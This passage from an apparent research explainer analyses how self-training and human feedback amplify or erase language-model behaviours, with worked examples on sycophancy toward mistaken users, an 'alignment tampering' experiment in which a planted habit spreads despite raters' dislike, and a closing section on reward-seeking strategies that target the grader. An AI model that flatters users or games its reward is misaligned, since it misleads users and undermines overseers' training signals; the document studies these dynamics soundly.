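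Actual training had a similar benefit. Of 134 difficult maths problems outside the training data, 66 initially had a wrong majority answer. After 20 steps of training on majority votes, the majority answer was correct for 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance differences between samples would produce. Only about 4% of the initially correct majority answers became wrong.

Correct labels still gave better results than majority votes. On the full set of 500 problems, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of a 64-response vote from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training with correct labels raised it to 84.5%. The training runs were also short and used a single model.

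### When errors add up

The two accounts are compatible because in both, the outcome depends on whether the pushes from different questions share a direction. In Ding's model they do, since all questions have the same two answers and a part in common. Wilson and colleagues used maths problems, where a wrong answer of 15 to one problem has little in common with a wrong answer of 240 to another.

Training length also matters, because a shared drift can be too small to notice early on and still grow. Wilson and colleagues trained for only about 20 steps, while He and colleagues' more stable runs took hundreds of steps to collapse. Wilson and colleagues' results already showed a slight sign of drift, as the errors from successive updates between steps 3 and 11 added up a little faster than unrelated errors would have. Wilson and colleagues expect cancellation to fail when the same misconception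 affects many questions, or when the model revisits the same questions until their errors accumulate.

Agreement with mistaken users is probably one case where errors add up. Votes for agreement about Sydney and about a medical myth concern different facts, but both reward going along with the user. If agreement leads at 60% on every prompt, the votes all push the same way on average, so they don't cancel out.

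A shared tendency to agree could also spread to prompts where correction starts out ahead. Suppose agreement leads on 70% of prompts and correction on the other 30%. If voting affected each prompt separately, repeated rounds would leave the average agreement rate at about 70%. A shared tendency to agree could raise it well above that. If the proportions were reversed, a shared tendency to correct users could push the agreement rate well below 30%. None of these experiments trained a model on such a trait, so the size of the effect is unknown.

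## How minority behaviours disappear and whether they return

A behaviour can disappear from a self-trained model because a round happens to draw no examples of it, or because the selection rule rejects the examples that were drawn. Larger samples make it less likely that a round will miss the behaviour entirely, but they don't stop the rule from rejecting it.

### Loss by chance

If a behaviour appears in a fraction q of replies to a prompt, the chance that n independent replies contain no example of it is (1 − q)ⁿ. The table gives this chance as a percentage.

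| Behaviour rate | 10 replies | 50 replies | 200 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | <0.1 | <0.1 |
| 5% | 60 | 8 | <0.1 |
| 1% | 90 | 61 | 13 |
| 0.1% | 99 | 95 | 82 |

Suppose developers draw ten replies to the Sydney prompt each round and train the model on all of them. If the model fits them perfectly, the expected agreement rate stays at 60%, but the actual rate changes randomly from round to round until all ten replies agree with the user or all ten correct him. After that, the other behaviour never returns. A standard approximation from population genetics puts the average time until this loss at about 13 rounds, or about 67 rounds with 50 replies per round.

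The rate of agreement eventually reaches either 100% or 0%. Because the expected rate stays at its initial 60%, agreement takes over in 60% of runs and correction in the other 40%. Likewise, a behaviour that starts at 5% takes over in 5% of runs. This isn't sharpening, because the majority behaviour has no advantage beyond its higher starting rate.

In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues described this kind of loss as part of "model collapse". They found that when models train repeatedly on generated data, the rare parts of the original data, known as the tails, disappear first.

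More recent work has shown that the outcome depends on where the data come from and how much there is. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, analyse a simple language model that estimates next-token probabilities by counting. They measure error as the expected squared distance between the model's probabilities and the original ones. Let R be the error after the first fit. If every round uses n samples and a share α of them comes fresh from the original source, the error settles at

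R / (1 − (1 − 1/n)(1 − α)²).

With no fresh data, the error grows until one option has all the probability. It is then n times the initial error R, where n is the number of samples per round. With 50 samples per round, the error reaches 50 times R, but using 10% fresh data keeps it below five times R. If fresh data is used and the sample size also grows without limit, the error falls to zero.

Larger samples help preserve minority behaviours even without fresh data. If the Sydney loop drew 10 replies, then 20, then 40, doubling each round, the chance that two replies differ would settle, on average, at about 81% of its starting value. However, these results assume that each prompt has separate probabilities, which isn't true of a neural network.

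### Loss by selection

A selection rule that favours the majority removes a minority behaviour much faster than chance does. Under a majority vote among three samples, a behaviour at 5% falls to 0.7% in one round and below 0.02% in two. Repeating the whole run helps distinguish the two causes, because selection usually removes the same behaviour each time, while chance removes different ones.

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracks individual maths problems as three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters are trained on majority votes, each taken over 64 responses. On many problems, correct answers competed with wrong ones early in training and then almost vanished. The "extinction window" is the early period when the correct answer can still win.

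To detect when one answer takes over, Lin and colleagues use the flip rate, the share of the last five steps in which a problem's majority answer changed. Calculating it doesn't require the correct answer. A high flip rate means the majority answer is still unsettled, and a sharp fall means one answer has taken over. For Llama-3.2-3B on a set of 500 problems, correct answers made up 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and 3.3% after it collapsed, though these figures seem to cover only the problems that went wrong. The flip rate stayed high for about the first third of training and fell earlier on harder problem sets.

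Across the three models and two of the problem sets, 21.6% of problems got substantially worse and only 0.7% counted as newly learned. The definitions exaggerate this contrast. A problem counted as degraded if its accuracy started at 50% or more and fell by over 20 points. It counted as learned only if its accuracy rose from below 15% to at least 50%, so a rise from 30% to 90% was excluded.

Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. For Llama-3.2-3B, Lin and colleagues classify 53.8% of the 500 problems as degraded, with accuracy on those problems falling by an average of 63 points, and report almost no gains elsewhere. That implies overall accuracy fell by about 34 points, yet they report that it rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. The figures may come from different points in training. The losses also varied greatly between models, and only 0.8% of the problems degraded for Qwen3-4B.

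The degraded problems aren't typical cases of a majority displacing a minority, either, because the correct answer started with at least half of the responses. Voting on each problem separately should have strengthened it. Training on other problems in the same run more likely caused the decline. Length of training probably matters too. Wilson and colleagues saw only about 4% of initially correct majority answers turn wrong, but they trained for 20 steps, whereas Lin and colleagues went through the 500 problems 30 times.

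Lin and colleagues then tried to protect correct minorities. Their method reduces rewards while the majority answer is unstable, gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes, and often skips problems where one answer has locked in after a contest. Average accuracy across four problem sets was 2 to 5 points higher than with ordinary majority voting. Because a minority answer needs a quarter of the votes to be rewarded, though, the rule would usually protect corrections in the Sydney example at 40% but almost never at 5%.

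### Higher accuracy, fewer solvable problems

Rare correct solutions can also disappear in reinforcement learning with a correctness check, because the model still trains on its own samples even though the reward comes from outside it. Researchers look for this loss with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

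Suppose training raises a model's success rate on one problem from 50% to 95% but lowers it on another from 2% to 0.1%. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 26% to 48%. With 256 attempts, however, the average chance of solving a problem at least once falls from almost 100% to 61%, because the model now rarely solves the second problem.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across several model families. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine points at 128 attempts.

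A model given many attempts could guess the right number by chance, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school-level problems that the models had solved. The starting model had produced at least one valid solution to 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of its 25, so lucky guesses explain little of the result on these problems.

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) counted the questions each model solved at least once, allowing up to 16,384 attempts on some tasks. The table shows how the set of solved questions changed with training.

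| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Share of earlier successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 6.8% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 3.1% |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 2.0% |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 0.9% |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 0.9% |
| OLMo-2-0425-1B (maths only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 12.0% |

Losses outnumber gains in every row. Sampling noise alone should produce about as many gains as losses, so it could explain 16 gains against 23 losses but not 48 against 175. Even so, four of the six models kept more than 96% of their earlier successes.

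Sharpening can reduce variety without any training. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied power sampling with an exponent of 4 to Qwen3-4B-Base. On 500 maths problems, single-attempt accuracy rose from 71.1% to 73.5%, but the number of problems solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 408 to 400.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with the reasoning models they started from. Most of the gains came from finishing within the token limit more often or getting more of the finished answers right. Newly solved problems, minus newly lost ones, added at most 2.1 percentage points. This supports the view that training mainly makes existing successes more reliable. However, the comparison used only eight attempts per problem, so it provides little evidence about solutions that take hundreds of attempts to find.

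Other results suggest that the training method matters. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), models trained with GRPO had the best accuracy on one attempt but fell below the starting model at 512 attempts. A method that only penalises wrong responses did better than the starting model at large numbers of attempts, probably because it never raises the probability of particular correct solutions at the expense of others.

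Ordinary GRPO doesn't always narrow a model. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026), it raised the share of problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved within 256 attempts from 57.8% to 60.0%, a difference of two problems out of 90.

Researchers also disagree about the effect of longer training. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that models narrow at first and can broaden later. But on two maths benchmarks, Wu and colleagues found that the range of solved problems grew partway through training and then ended below its starting level.

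Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, some much rarer than others, and then used reinforcement learning on different mixes of digits. Training on common digits narrowed the range the network could recognise, while training on rare digits broadened it at first, but then the network gradually forgot the common ones. On this account, long training helps most in areas where the starting model is weak and has little to forget.

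### When models stop expressing doubt

Self-training can also remove useful habits that no score measures directly. Reasoning models often write words such as "wait" or "maybe" before checking a step or trying another approach. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when training removes these expressions of doubt.

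A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote solutions either unaided or with a correct solution in the prompt. On a sample of 100 problems, unaided responses averaged 13,054 tokens and 182.5 words of doubt. With the solution available, the averages fell to 1,873 tokens and 8.8 words of doubt. Words of doubt also fell per token, to about a third of the unaided rate.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct responses of one type or the other. The table gives accuracy in per cent on four sets of maths problems.

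| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Unaided responses | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| Responses written with the solution | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

Training the model on its own unaided responses changed it little. The damage came from imitating confident responses that relied on information the model wouldn't have later. Filtering for correctness would not have prevented this, because every response in both training sets was correct.

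The responses written with the solution also differed in other ways, so Kim and colleagues tested the effect of expressing doubt more directly. They penalised ten words that express doubt during reinforcement learning with a correctness reward. Accuracy fell again, though by less, perhaps because the model could still express doubt with other words.

*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), a related paper by several of the same researchers, reports a different experiment. They told models to reason without expressing doubt, then fine-tuned each model on 800 of its own correct responses. Accuracy fell from 13.3% to 6.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 16.7% to 3.3% for Qwen3-8B-Base. These percentages are all multiples of one thirtieth, so the test may have had only 30 questions, and the drops would then be two and four questions.

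Repeated training can make the loss of minority behaviours worse. Kim and colleagues studied a method in which a copy of the model sees the solution and acts as the teacher. When they gradually updated the teacher to follow the latest model, responses shortened more sharply and accuracy fell further than with a fixed teacher. They suggest that as the model becomes more confident, so does the teacher, which then trains the model to be even more confident.

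Less doubt isn't always harmful. In chemistry, the same method improved performance while shortening the responses. The chemistry dataset had only six main types of problem, so the model had less need to reconsider its approach. Self-training can also increase doubt. Ordinary GRPO with a correctness reward did so in the 7-billion-parameter model, and accuracy improved slightly.

### Bringing a behaviour back

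A behaviour that no longer appears may still have some probability. Wu and colleagues point out that a softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into token probabilities, never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. If 1,024 attempts produce no example of a behaviour, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. But sampling training text with a cut-off such as top-p can exclude the behaviour from that text completely.

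Prompting can bring back a rare behaviour if it hasn't become too rare. Suppose a new instruction multiplies the odds that a model corrects the user by 100. If the correction rate has fallen to 1%, the instruction raises it to about 50%. If the rate has fallen to one in a million, the instruction raises it to only 0.01%.

Zhang and colleagues found that their model consistently opened its solutions with "Alright" after reinforcement learning. When they forced the starting model to begin with that word, its accuracy on 120 competition problems rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, about 35% of the gain from reinforcement learning. A single word can therefore bring out abilities that a model rarely uses. However, they didn't test the cue on a sharpened model, so the result doesn't show that prompting can reverse heavy sharpening.

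In principle, a higher temperature can undo some sharpening. If the first word determines whether the model agrees about Sydney, a temperature of T divides the log-odds of agreement by T. Two rounds of the power rule with an exponent of 2 raise agreement from 60% to 84%, and a temperature of 4 would bring it back to 60%. After eight rounds, the required temperature would be 256. Temperature affects every token, so the rest of the reply would become gibberish well before the temperature got that high. These are calculations for an idealised case, not experimental results.

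**The starting model** is the safest source of lost behaviours, if developers have kept it. Zhang and colleagues generated most of each response with the starting model and took tokens from the trained model only where the two models' most likely next tokens differed, at about 4% of positions. With one attempt per problem, this kept 90.5% of the improvement from training. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. However, both models must run at every step.

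**Further training** can permanently raise the rate of a rare behaviour, but methods that learn from the model's own samples work only if the behaviour appears in those samples. The table shows how quickly the number of samples needed grows as the behaviour becomes rarer.

| Behaviour rate | Chance that 8 replies include it | Replies needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 98% | 6 |
| 5% | 34% | 59 |
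| 1% | 8% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 29,956 |

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about difficult problems. If none of the sampled solutions is correct, training has no successful reasoning to reinforce, so it can continue on the same problem for a long time without increasing the chance of a correct answer.

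Supervised fine-tuning avoids this difficulty if developers have saved examples or can obtain them elsewhere. Each example also has the strongest effect when the behaviour is rare. On the log-odds scale, a behaviour at 0.01% is only about three times as far from an even split as one at 5%, but drawing it from the model takes about 500 times as many samples.

Some experiments support the use of outside examples. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with supervised fine-tuning and, separately, with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning maintained or increased the number of solvable problems on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, a teacher-guided curriculum raised Qwen3-1.7B's success rate at 256 attempts to 70.0%, ten percentage points above ordinary GRPO.

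The effects of outside help during training don't always last, however. Yang tried five ways of giving an 8-billion-parameter model the physical set-up of problems it almost never solved. The help changed the model's behaviour during training, but when the model faced new problems without it, there was no clear improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning.

A recovered behaviour can also disappear again if training continues with the same selection rule. For example, if the rule is a majority vote between agreement and correction, retraining that raises corrections from 1% to 30% restores them only temporarily, because 30% is still below the 50% tipping point.

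## When an outside reward does the selecting

Majority votes and likelihood scores favour whatever the model already produces most. An outside reward, such as a rater's preference or a correctness check, does not depend on how common a response is, so it can turn a rare behaviour into the dominant one. The first premise of the runaway argument therefore fails. A tendency can still grow until it is almost certain, but the reward determines which one.

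### Picking one output from several

Image generators such as Midjourney offer four pictures for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. Some of the chosen pictures end up in public datasets that developers can use to train later models. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyse this loop mathematically in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*.

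In each round, the model produces K outputs and a person picks one. A reward r(x) describes how much people like output x, and the chance that they pick it is e^r(x) divided by the sum of e^r over all K outputs. When people choose between two outputs whose rewards differ by 1, they pick the one with the higher reward 73% of the time. The next model trains only on the picked outputs and, in the idealised theory, fits them perfectly.

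An output's new probability is its old probability times the average, over random sets of K − 1 rivals, of

K · e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + the rivals' total).

This multiplier can never exceed K, so showing people only a few outputs limits how fast anything can grow. As K increases, chance differences between sets of rivals average out, and the update approaches

new p(x) = p(x) · e^r(x) / (the current average of e^r).

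The denominator is the same for every output, so each round adds the difference in reward to the log-odds between any two outputs, however common or rare they are.

### A rare behaviour takes over

Suppose a model corrects the user about Sydney only 5% of the time, but corrections receive a reward of 1 and agreements receive 0. The table shows the correction rate, in per cent, when people choose among different numbers of replies.

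| Replies to choose from | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 28 | 37 |
| 4 | 5 | 9 | 16 | 28 | 44 | 62 | 78 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 13 | 28 | 51 | 74 | 89 | 96 |

With unlimited replies, the log-odds of a correction start at −2.94, or 5%, and rise by exactly 1 per round, so corrections make up more than half of replies by the third round. Under the power rule with an exponent of 2, which favours likely replies, their share would fall from 5% to 0.3% in a single round.

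After t rounds, the loop has multiplied each starting probability by exp(t·r(x)) and rescaled. Penalised reinforcement learning does the same with the factor exp(r(x)/β), so t rounds give the same result as one run with β = 1/t, and each extra round corresponds to a weaker penalty. Ferbach and colleagues call this connection surprising, because the model is trained only to imitate what people picked, without access to the reward. The match is exact only in the limit of infinite K.

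The paper also proves that the loop converges to the outputs with the highest reward, and that these keep their starting proportions relative to each other. Suppose the 5% consists of blunt corrections at 4% and gentle ones at 1%, and people like both equally. Corrections end up at 100%, with 80% blunt and 20% gentle.

If people like gentle corrections slightly more than blunt ones, the final result is different. With rewards of 1 for gentle corrections, 0.9 for blunt ones and 0 for agreement, and starting rates of 1%, 19% and 80%, blunt corrections reach 90% after six rounds. But the log-odds of gentle over blunt corrections rise by 0.1 every round, so gentle corrections overtake blunt ones in round 30 and reach about 96% by round 60. A behaviour that dominates after a few rounds may therefore be displaced later by one with a slightly higher reward.

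The theory requires the best outputs to have some probability at the start. It predicts that a correction with a starting rate of one in a million will rise above one half in 14 rounds, but in practice people would almost never see such a reply, so they couldn't pick it.

Adding original data to every round keeps the rewarded behaviour from taking over completely. If the original data contain 5% corrections and make up a tenth of each training set, the correction rate settles at about 85%. If the original data make up half of each set, it settles at about 29%. Ferbach and colleagues prove more generally that such a mixture raises the average reward while keeping the model within a bounded distance of the original distribution.

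### Variance in reward, and traits that come along

The loop's speed depends on how much the reward varies between outputs. Write w for e^r. In the limit of unlimited K, one round changes the average of w to the average of w² divided by the average of w. Since the average of w² is the variance plus the square of the average,

new average of w = old average of w + variance of w / old average of w.

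At a 5% correction rate, the average is 1.086 and the variance is 0.140, so the average rises by 0.129. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, for any K, the average rises by at least (K − 1)/K times the variance, divided by the highest possible value of w. The average stops rising only when every remaining output has the same reward. Those outputs can still differ from one another, as the blunt and gentle corrections do.

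The same calculation works for traits that nobody is rewarding. If g measures any trait of a response, one round changes its average by

covariance of g and w / average of w.

Evolutionary biologists call this the Price equation. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive it for reinforcement learning and call changes in traits that the reward does not target "trait hitchhiking". If corrections include an apology 60% of the time and agreements never do, apologies rise from 3% of all replies to 57% after six rounds, even if people don't care about apologies. Soubki and colleagues found that the equation closely tracked measured traits in language models trained with GRPO.

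### When human feedback favours agreement

Whether human feedback makes a model more sycophantic depends on whether agreeing replies tend to get higher rewards. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns to predict people's preferences and the language model is then trained to increase the scores the reward model gives it.

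In penalised training, the change in the agreement rate p is proportional to p(1 − p) times the difference between the average of exp(reward/β) among agreeing replies and its average among corrections. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.24 when the model agrees 60% of the time and 0.01 when it agrees 1% of the time, so a model that reliably corrects the user changes little in a single weak round.

For best-of-n, the change is exactly

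n · covariance of g and U^(n−1),

where g is 1 for agreement and 0 for correction, and U is the share of the model's replies that score no higher than this one. As a check, suppose the model agrees 60% of the time and every agreement scores above every correction. Agreements then have an average U of 0.7 and corrections 0.2. With n = 2, the change is 2 × 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.24, which raises agreement to 84%. That is also the chance that at least one of two replies agrees.

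As n increases, the power n − 1 gives more weight to the best replies, so the average reward can wrongly predict which behaviour will grow. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which agreement is better on average but a few corrections are outstanding. If 4% of replies are outstanding corrections, 60% are agreements and 36% are ordinary corrections, ranked from highest to lowest reward, the agreement rate under best-of-n is 0.96ⁿ − 0.36ⁿ. This is 83% for n = 4, 52% for n = 16 and 7% for n = 64. Because repeated rounds of best-of-n with a fixed reward multiply the number of draws, these are also the rates after one, two and three rounds of best-of-4. A test after one round would suggest that agreement was growing, but further rounds with the same reward would reduce it towards zero.

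The reward comes from comparisons between pairs of replies. Only pairs with one agreement and one correction show directly whether raters prefer agreement or correction. For each such pair, this preference can be measured as the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreement. Shapira and colleagues prove that the average of these log-odds equals the average reward gap between the two kinds of reply, provided that there are enough comparisons and the reward model can reproduce the raters' choices exactly.

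A slight preference among raters can therefore have a large effect over many rounds. If they prefer the agreement 55% of the time in every mixed pair, its reward is 0.20 higher. In the unlimited version of the curation loop, ten rounds would raise agreement from 60% to 92%. The raters' preference compounds whatever the model's own tendency was, so even agreement that started at 5% would pass 50% in the fifteenth round.

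Agreements can, however, win most comparisons and still get a lower average reward than corrections. Suppose raters prefer the agreement 60% of the time in nine out of ten mixed pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where it is dangerously wrong. Agreements win 54% of comparisons overall, yet the average log-odds are −0.09, so corrections get the higher average reward. Errors in the reward model also weaken the guarantee. If its predictions are off by two percentage points on average, and all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, the average log-odds must exceed 0.22 to guarantee that agreement has the higher reward, and the 55% preference falls just short of that.

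Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might prefer agreement because they find it more supportive or because they share the user's mistake. If the second reason is important, the bias should be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, but the researchers have not tested this.

Their experiments measured the reward gap on factual questions in which the user suggested an answer or challenged the model's previous one. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 replies when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the replies. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score.

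This figure is only a rough measure of a preference for sycophancy. The two sets of instructions may have produced different styles, and the researchers did not control for length or emotional tone. One of the listed prompt templates also has the user suggest the correct answer, so agreeing with it isn't a mistake.

With best-of-n, a larger n then made the selected reply agree more often on prompts where agreement had the higher average reward, and less often on the others. The gap predicted the direction of these changes even though the researchers had measured it on replies from a different model.

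A released model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts than the model it started from. But if the sign of the gap also decided the long-run outcome, a model that agreed 60% of the time on every prompt would end up agreeing on 30–40% of them. Both results can hold if agreement rose more on some prompts than it fell on others, or if the released model was trained with a different reward.

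Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change that would stop the rise, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward of every agreement with a false belief. If all agreements score 0.20 higher than all corrections, the penalty is 0.20. This only keeps agreement at its starting rate. It also requires software that reliably detects even subtle agreement, while training pushes the model to exploit the detector's mistakes.

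### A word that spreads because it accompanies quality

Human feedback can amplify even a behaviour that raters dislike. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) showed this in *Alignment Tampering* with a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained to link quality with the word "AI". When a prompt contained the phrase "can you", about half of the model's responses were good and kept mentioning AI, and the rest were poor and did not.

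GPT-4.1 ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst formed a training pair. Only the preferred response mentioned AI in 41% of pairs, and only the rejected one did in 0.1%. Twenty human raters produced a similar pattern on a smaller set, where the corresponding figures were 36% and 1.3%.

When two responses had nearly the same content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. But a reward model trained on the preference pairs scored the response with "AI" higher 77% of the time, because the pairs record only which response won, not why.

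Ordinary reinforcement learning and DPO both raised the share of responses that mentioned AI from 19% to 100%, and best-of-16 raised it from 20% to 60%. Only about a fifth of the prompts in the dataset contain "can you", so the habit must have spread well beyond the prompts that originally triggered it.

The word "AI" also spread when Hahm and colleagues used four independent reward models that preferred responses without it. Only the good responses mentioned AI, so picking the best response also picked the word. When the researchers trained a model whose responses were equally good with and without "AI", best-of-n no longer raised the rate at which the word appeared.

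In another version, the link held on all prompts. The share of responses mentioning AI rose from 45% with one draw to 65% with two, 82% with four and 97% with sixteen. If every response that mentioned AI had outranked every response that didn't, the share would have been 70% with two draws and 91% with four. The measured figures are only a little lower, which fits the covariance formula.

Hahm and colleagues then repeated the process to see whether fresh feedback would correct the problem. In each iteration, they sampled responses to 2,560 new prompts from the best model so far, had GPT-4.1 rank them and added the resulting pairs to the old ones. They trained a new reward model on all the pairs and restarted reinforcement learning from the initial model.

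The share of responses mentioning AI rose quickly towards 100% in the first three iterations, more slowly in the fourth and much less in the fifth. The table shows how the preference data changed, as a percentage of all pairs.

| Which response mentions AI | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Iteration 4 | Iteration 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the preferred one | 41.2 | 28.5 | 22.5 | 18.3 | 16.9 |
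| Both | 3.1 | 34.4 | 49.7 | 59.4 | 64.5 |
| Neither | 55.6 | 37.0 | 27.8 | 22.2 | 18.6 |
| Only the rejected one | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | <0.1 |

By the end of the first iteration, the best model mentioned AI almost every time. In most new pairs from such a model, both responses mention AI, so the reward model has to learn from other differences between them. The pairs that favour mentioning AI become a smaller share of its training data.

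This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Judging by the dataset sizes, the number of pairs in which only the preferred response mentions AI rose from about 2,100 to 2,600, and there were almost no pairs at any point in which only the rejected response did. Response quality also improved more slowly in the fifth iteration, so part of the suppression may reflect a reward model that was less effective at producing change of any kind.

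The growth reversed because each iteration changed the reward. Under a fixed reward, the favoured responses would have kept gaining log-odds every round. It is unknown whether the original problem arises without deliberate training, and Hahm and colleagues leave that question open.

### Whether the common format or the better one wins

Reinforcement learning often makes a model's responses more alike, for example by making one opening phrase or layout standard. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines this with a tool that breaks the network's internal activity into interpretable features. The changes during training were small, gradual and concentrated in features related to formatting. Adjusting those features directly (called steering) recovered about 80% of the improvement from reinforcement learning.

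The paper concludes that training mainly brings out what the model could already do. This leaves open whether one format wins because it was the most common at the start or because it led to more correct answers.

Ferbach and colleagues' limit shows that both can matter. Suppose a model answers a maths problem with code 80% of the time and is right in half of those attempts. It uses prose the other 20% of the time and is right in three-quarters of those. If only correctness earns a reward, repeated training on this one problem removes the wrong responses and keeps the correct ones in their starting proportions. Correct code starts at 40% of all responses and correct prose at 15%, so code ends up with 73% of the probability, although it is less accurate.

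If every round instead uses new problems and the model carries over only its preference for a format, prose has the higher average reward in each round. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the log-odds of prose rise by about 0.21 per round, and its probability passes one half in the seventh round. Whether the model ends up favouring the more common format or the more accurate one can therefore depend on whether it trains on the same problems each round.

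Ordinary reinforcement learning also gives common behaviours an advantage that they don't have in the idealised loop. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* lists "rich-get-richer dynamics" among the ways the starting model affects training. A simple version of the effect arises when the model has one adjustable score per behaviour and each update follows the gradient of the average reward. Each score then changes in proportion to the behaviour's current rate multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average reward.

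If three formats have starting rates of 5%, 45% and 50% and rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, the average reward is 0.455. The best format's score rises by about 0.03 times the step size (0.05 × 0.545), while the second-best format's score rises by about 0.20 times the step size (0.45 × 0.445). The best format therefore initially becomes less common relative to the second-best, whereas in the idealised loop it would become relatively more common from the first round.

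A high starting rate therefore helps in practice, but it isn't decisive. In Hahm and colleagues' experiment, the responses that mentioned AI started at only 19% and still took over, because they were much better than the alternatives.

### Raters who want opposite things

With a single fixed reward, every behaviour that receives less than the highest reward eventually disappears. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) show in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* that two competing rewards can preserve two behaviours indefinitely.

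They modify Ferbach and colleagues' loop so that each choice uses one reward with probability q and the other with probability 1 − q. In the limit of unlimited K, an output's probability is multiplied each round by

q · e^r₁(x) / (average of e^r₁) + (1 − q) · e^r₂(x) / (average of e^r₂).

Dividing by each group's average reward keeps agreement and correction in balance. When agreement becomes common, the average reward among people who like agreement is already high, so another agreeing reply counts for less. Corrections have become rare, so the average among people who like corrections is low and each correction counts for more.

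Suppose 70% of choices come from people who give agreement a reward of D and correction 0, and 30% come from people with the opposite preference. Setting the multipliers for both behaviours to 1 gives the stable agreement rate,

(0.7 · e^D − 0.3) / (e^D − 1).

With D = 3, agreement settles at 72%, whether it starts at 5% or 95%. With D = 1, it settles at 93%. Below D = 0.85, corrections disappear, because the people who like them don't choose them consistently enough to make up for being outnumbered. As D grows, agreement approaches 70%, so each group's favourite ends up with a share equal to that group's share of the choices.

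Falahati and colleagues also prove bounds for more general cases, where each group's favourite region contains many outputs. For D = 3, the agreement rate lies between 68% and 74%. When the groups' preferences are completely separate, they show that the result matches a weighted Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule in economics for dividing a benefit between parties with different amounts of influence.

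The proof assumes that outputs outside the two favourite regions always lose probability, but a good compromise can gain it. With D = 3, a reply that gently mentions Canberra while helping with the trip would die out if both groups gave it a reward of 2, but would spread if both gave it 2.5.

The stability also depends on keeping the two sets of choices separate. If developers pool everyone's comparisons and train one reward model on them, agreement wins 68% of the mixed pairs when D = 3. The reward model gives agreement an advantage of about 0.76, and repeatedly optimising that fixed reward drives corrections towards zero. Standard RLHF usually works this way, so raters who disagree do not by themselves protect a minority behaviour.

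### Traits that pay off in many tasks

A model normally trains on many tasks at once, and a trait that earns reward in all of them has more chances to grow. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more or less common. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which the model works out what its grader will reward and tries to provide it.

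A small calculation shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose training has 100 updates, and each adds 0.1 to the log-odds of whatever strategy earned the reward. In a single environment, a trick specific to that environment and a general strategy can each gain up to 10. If the updates are spread evenly over 20 environments, each specific trick can gain at most 0.5, while the general strategy can still gain 10.

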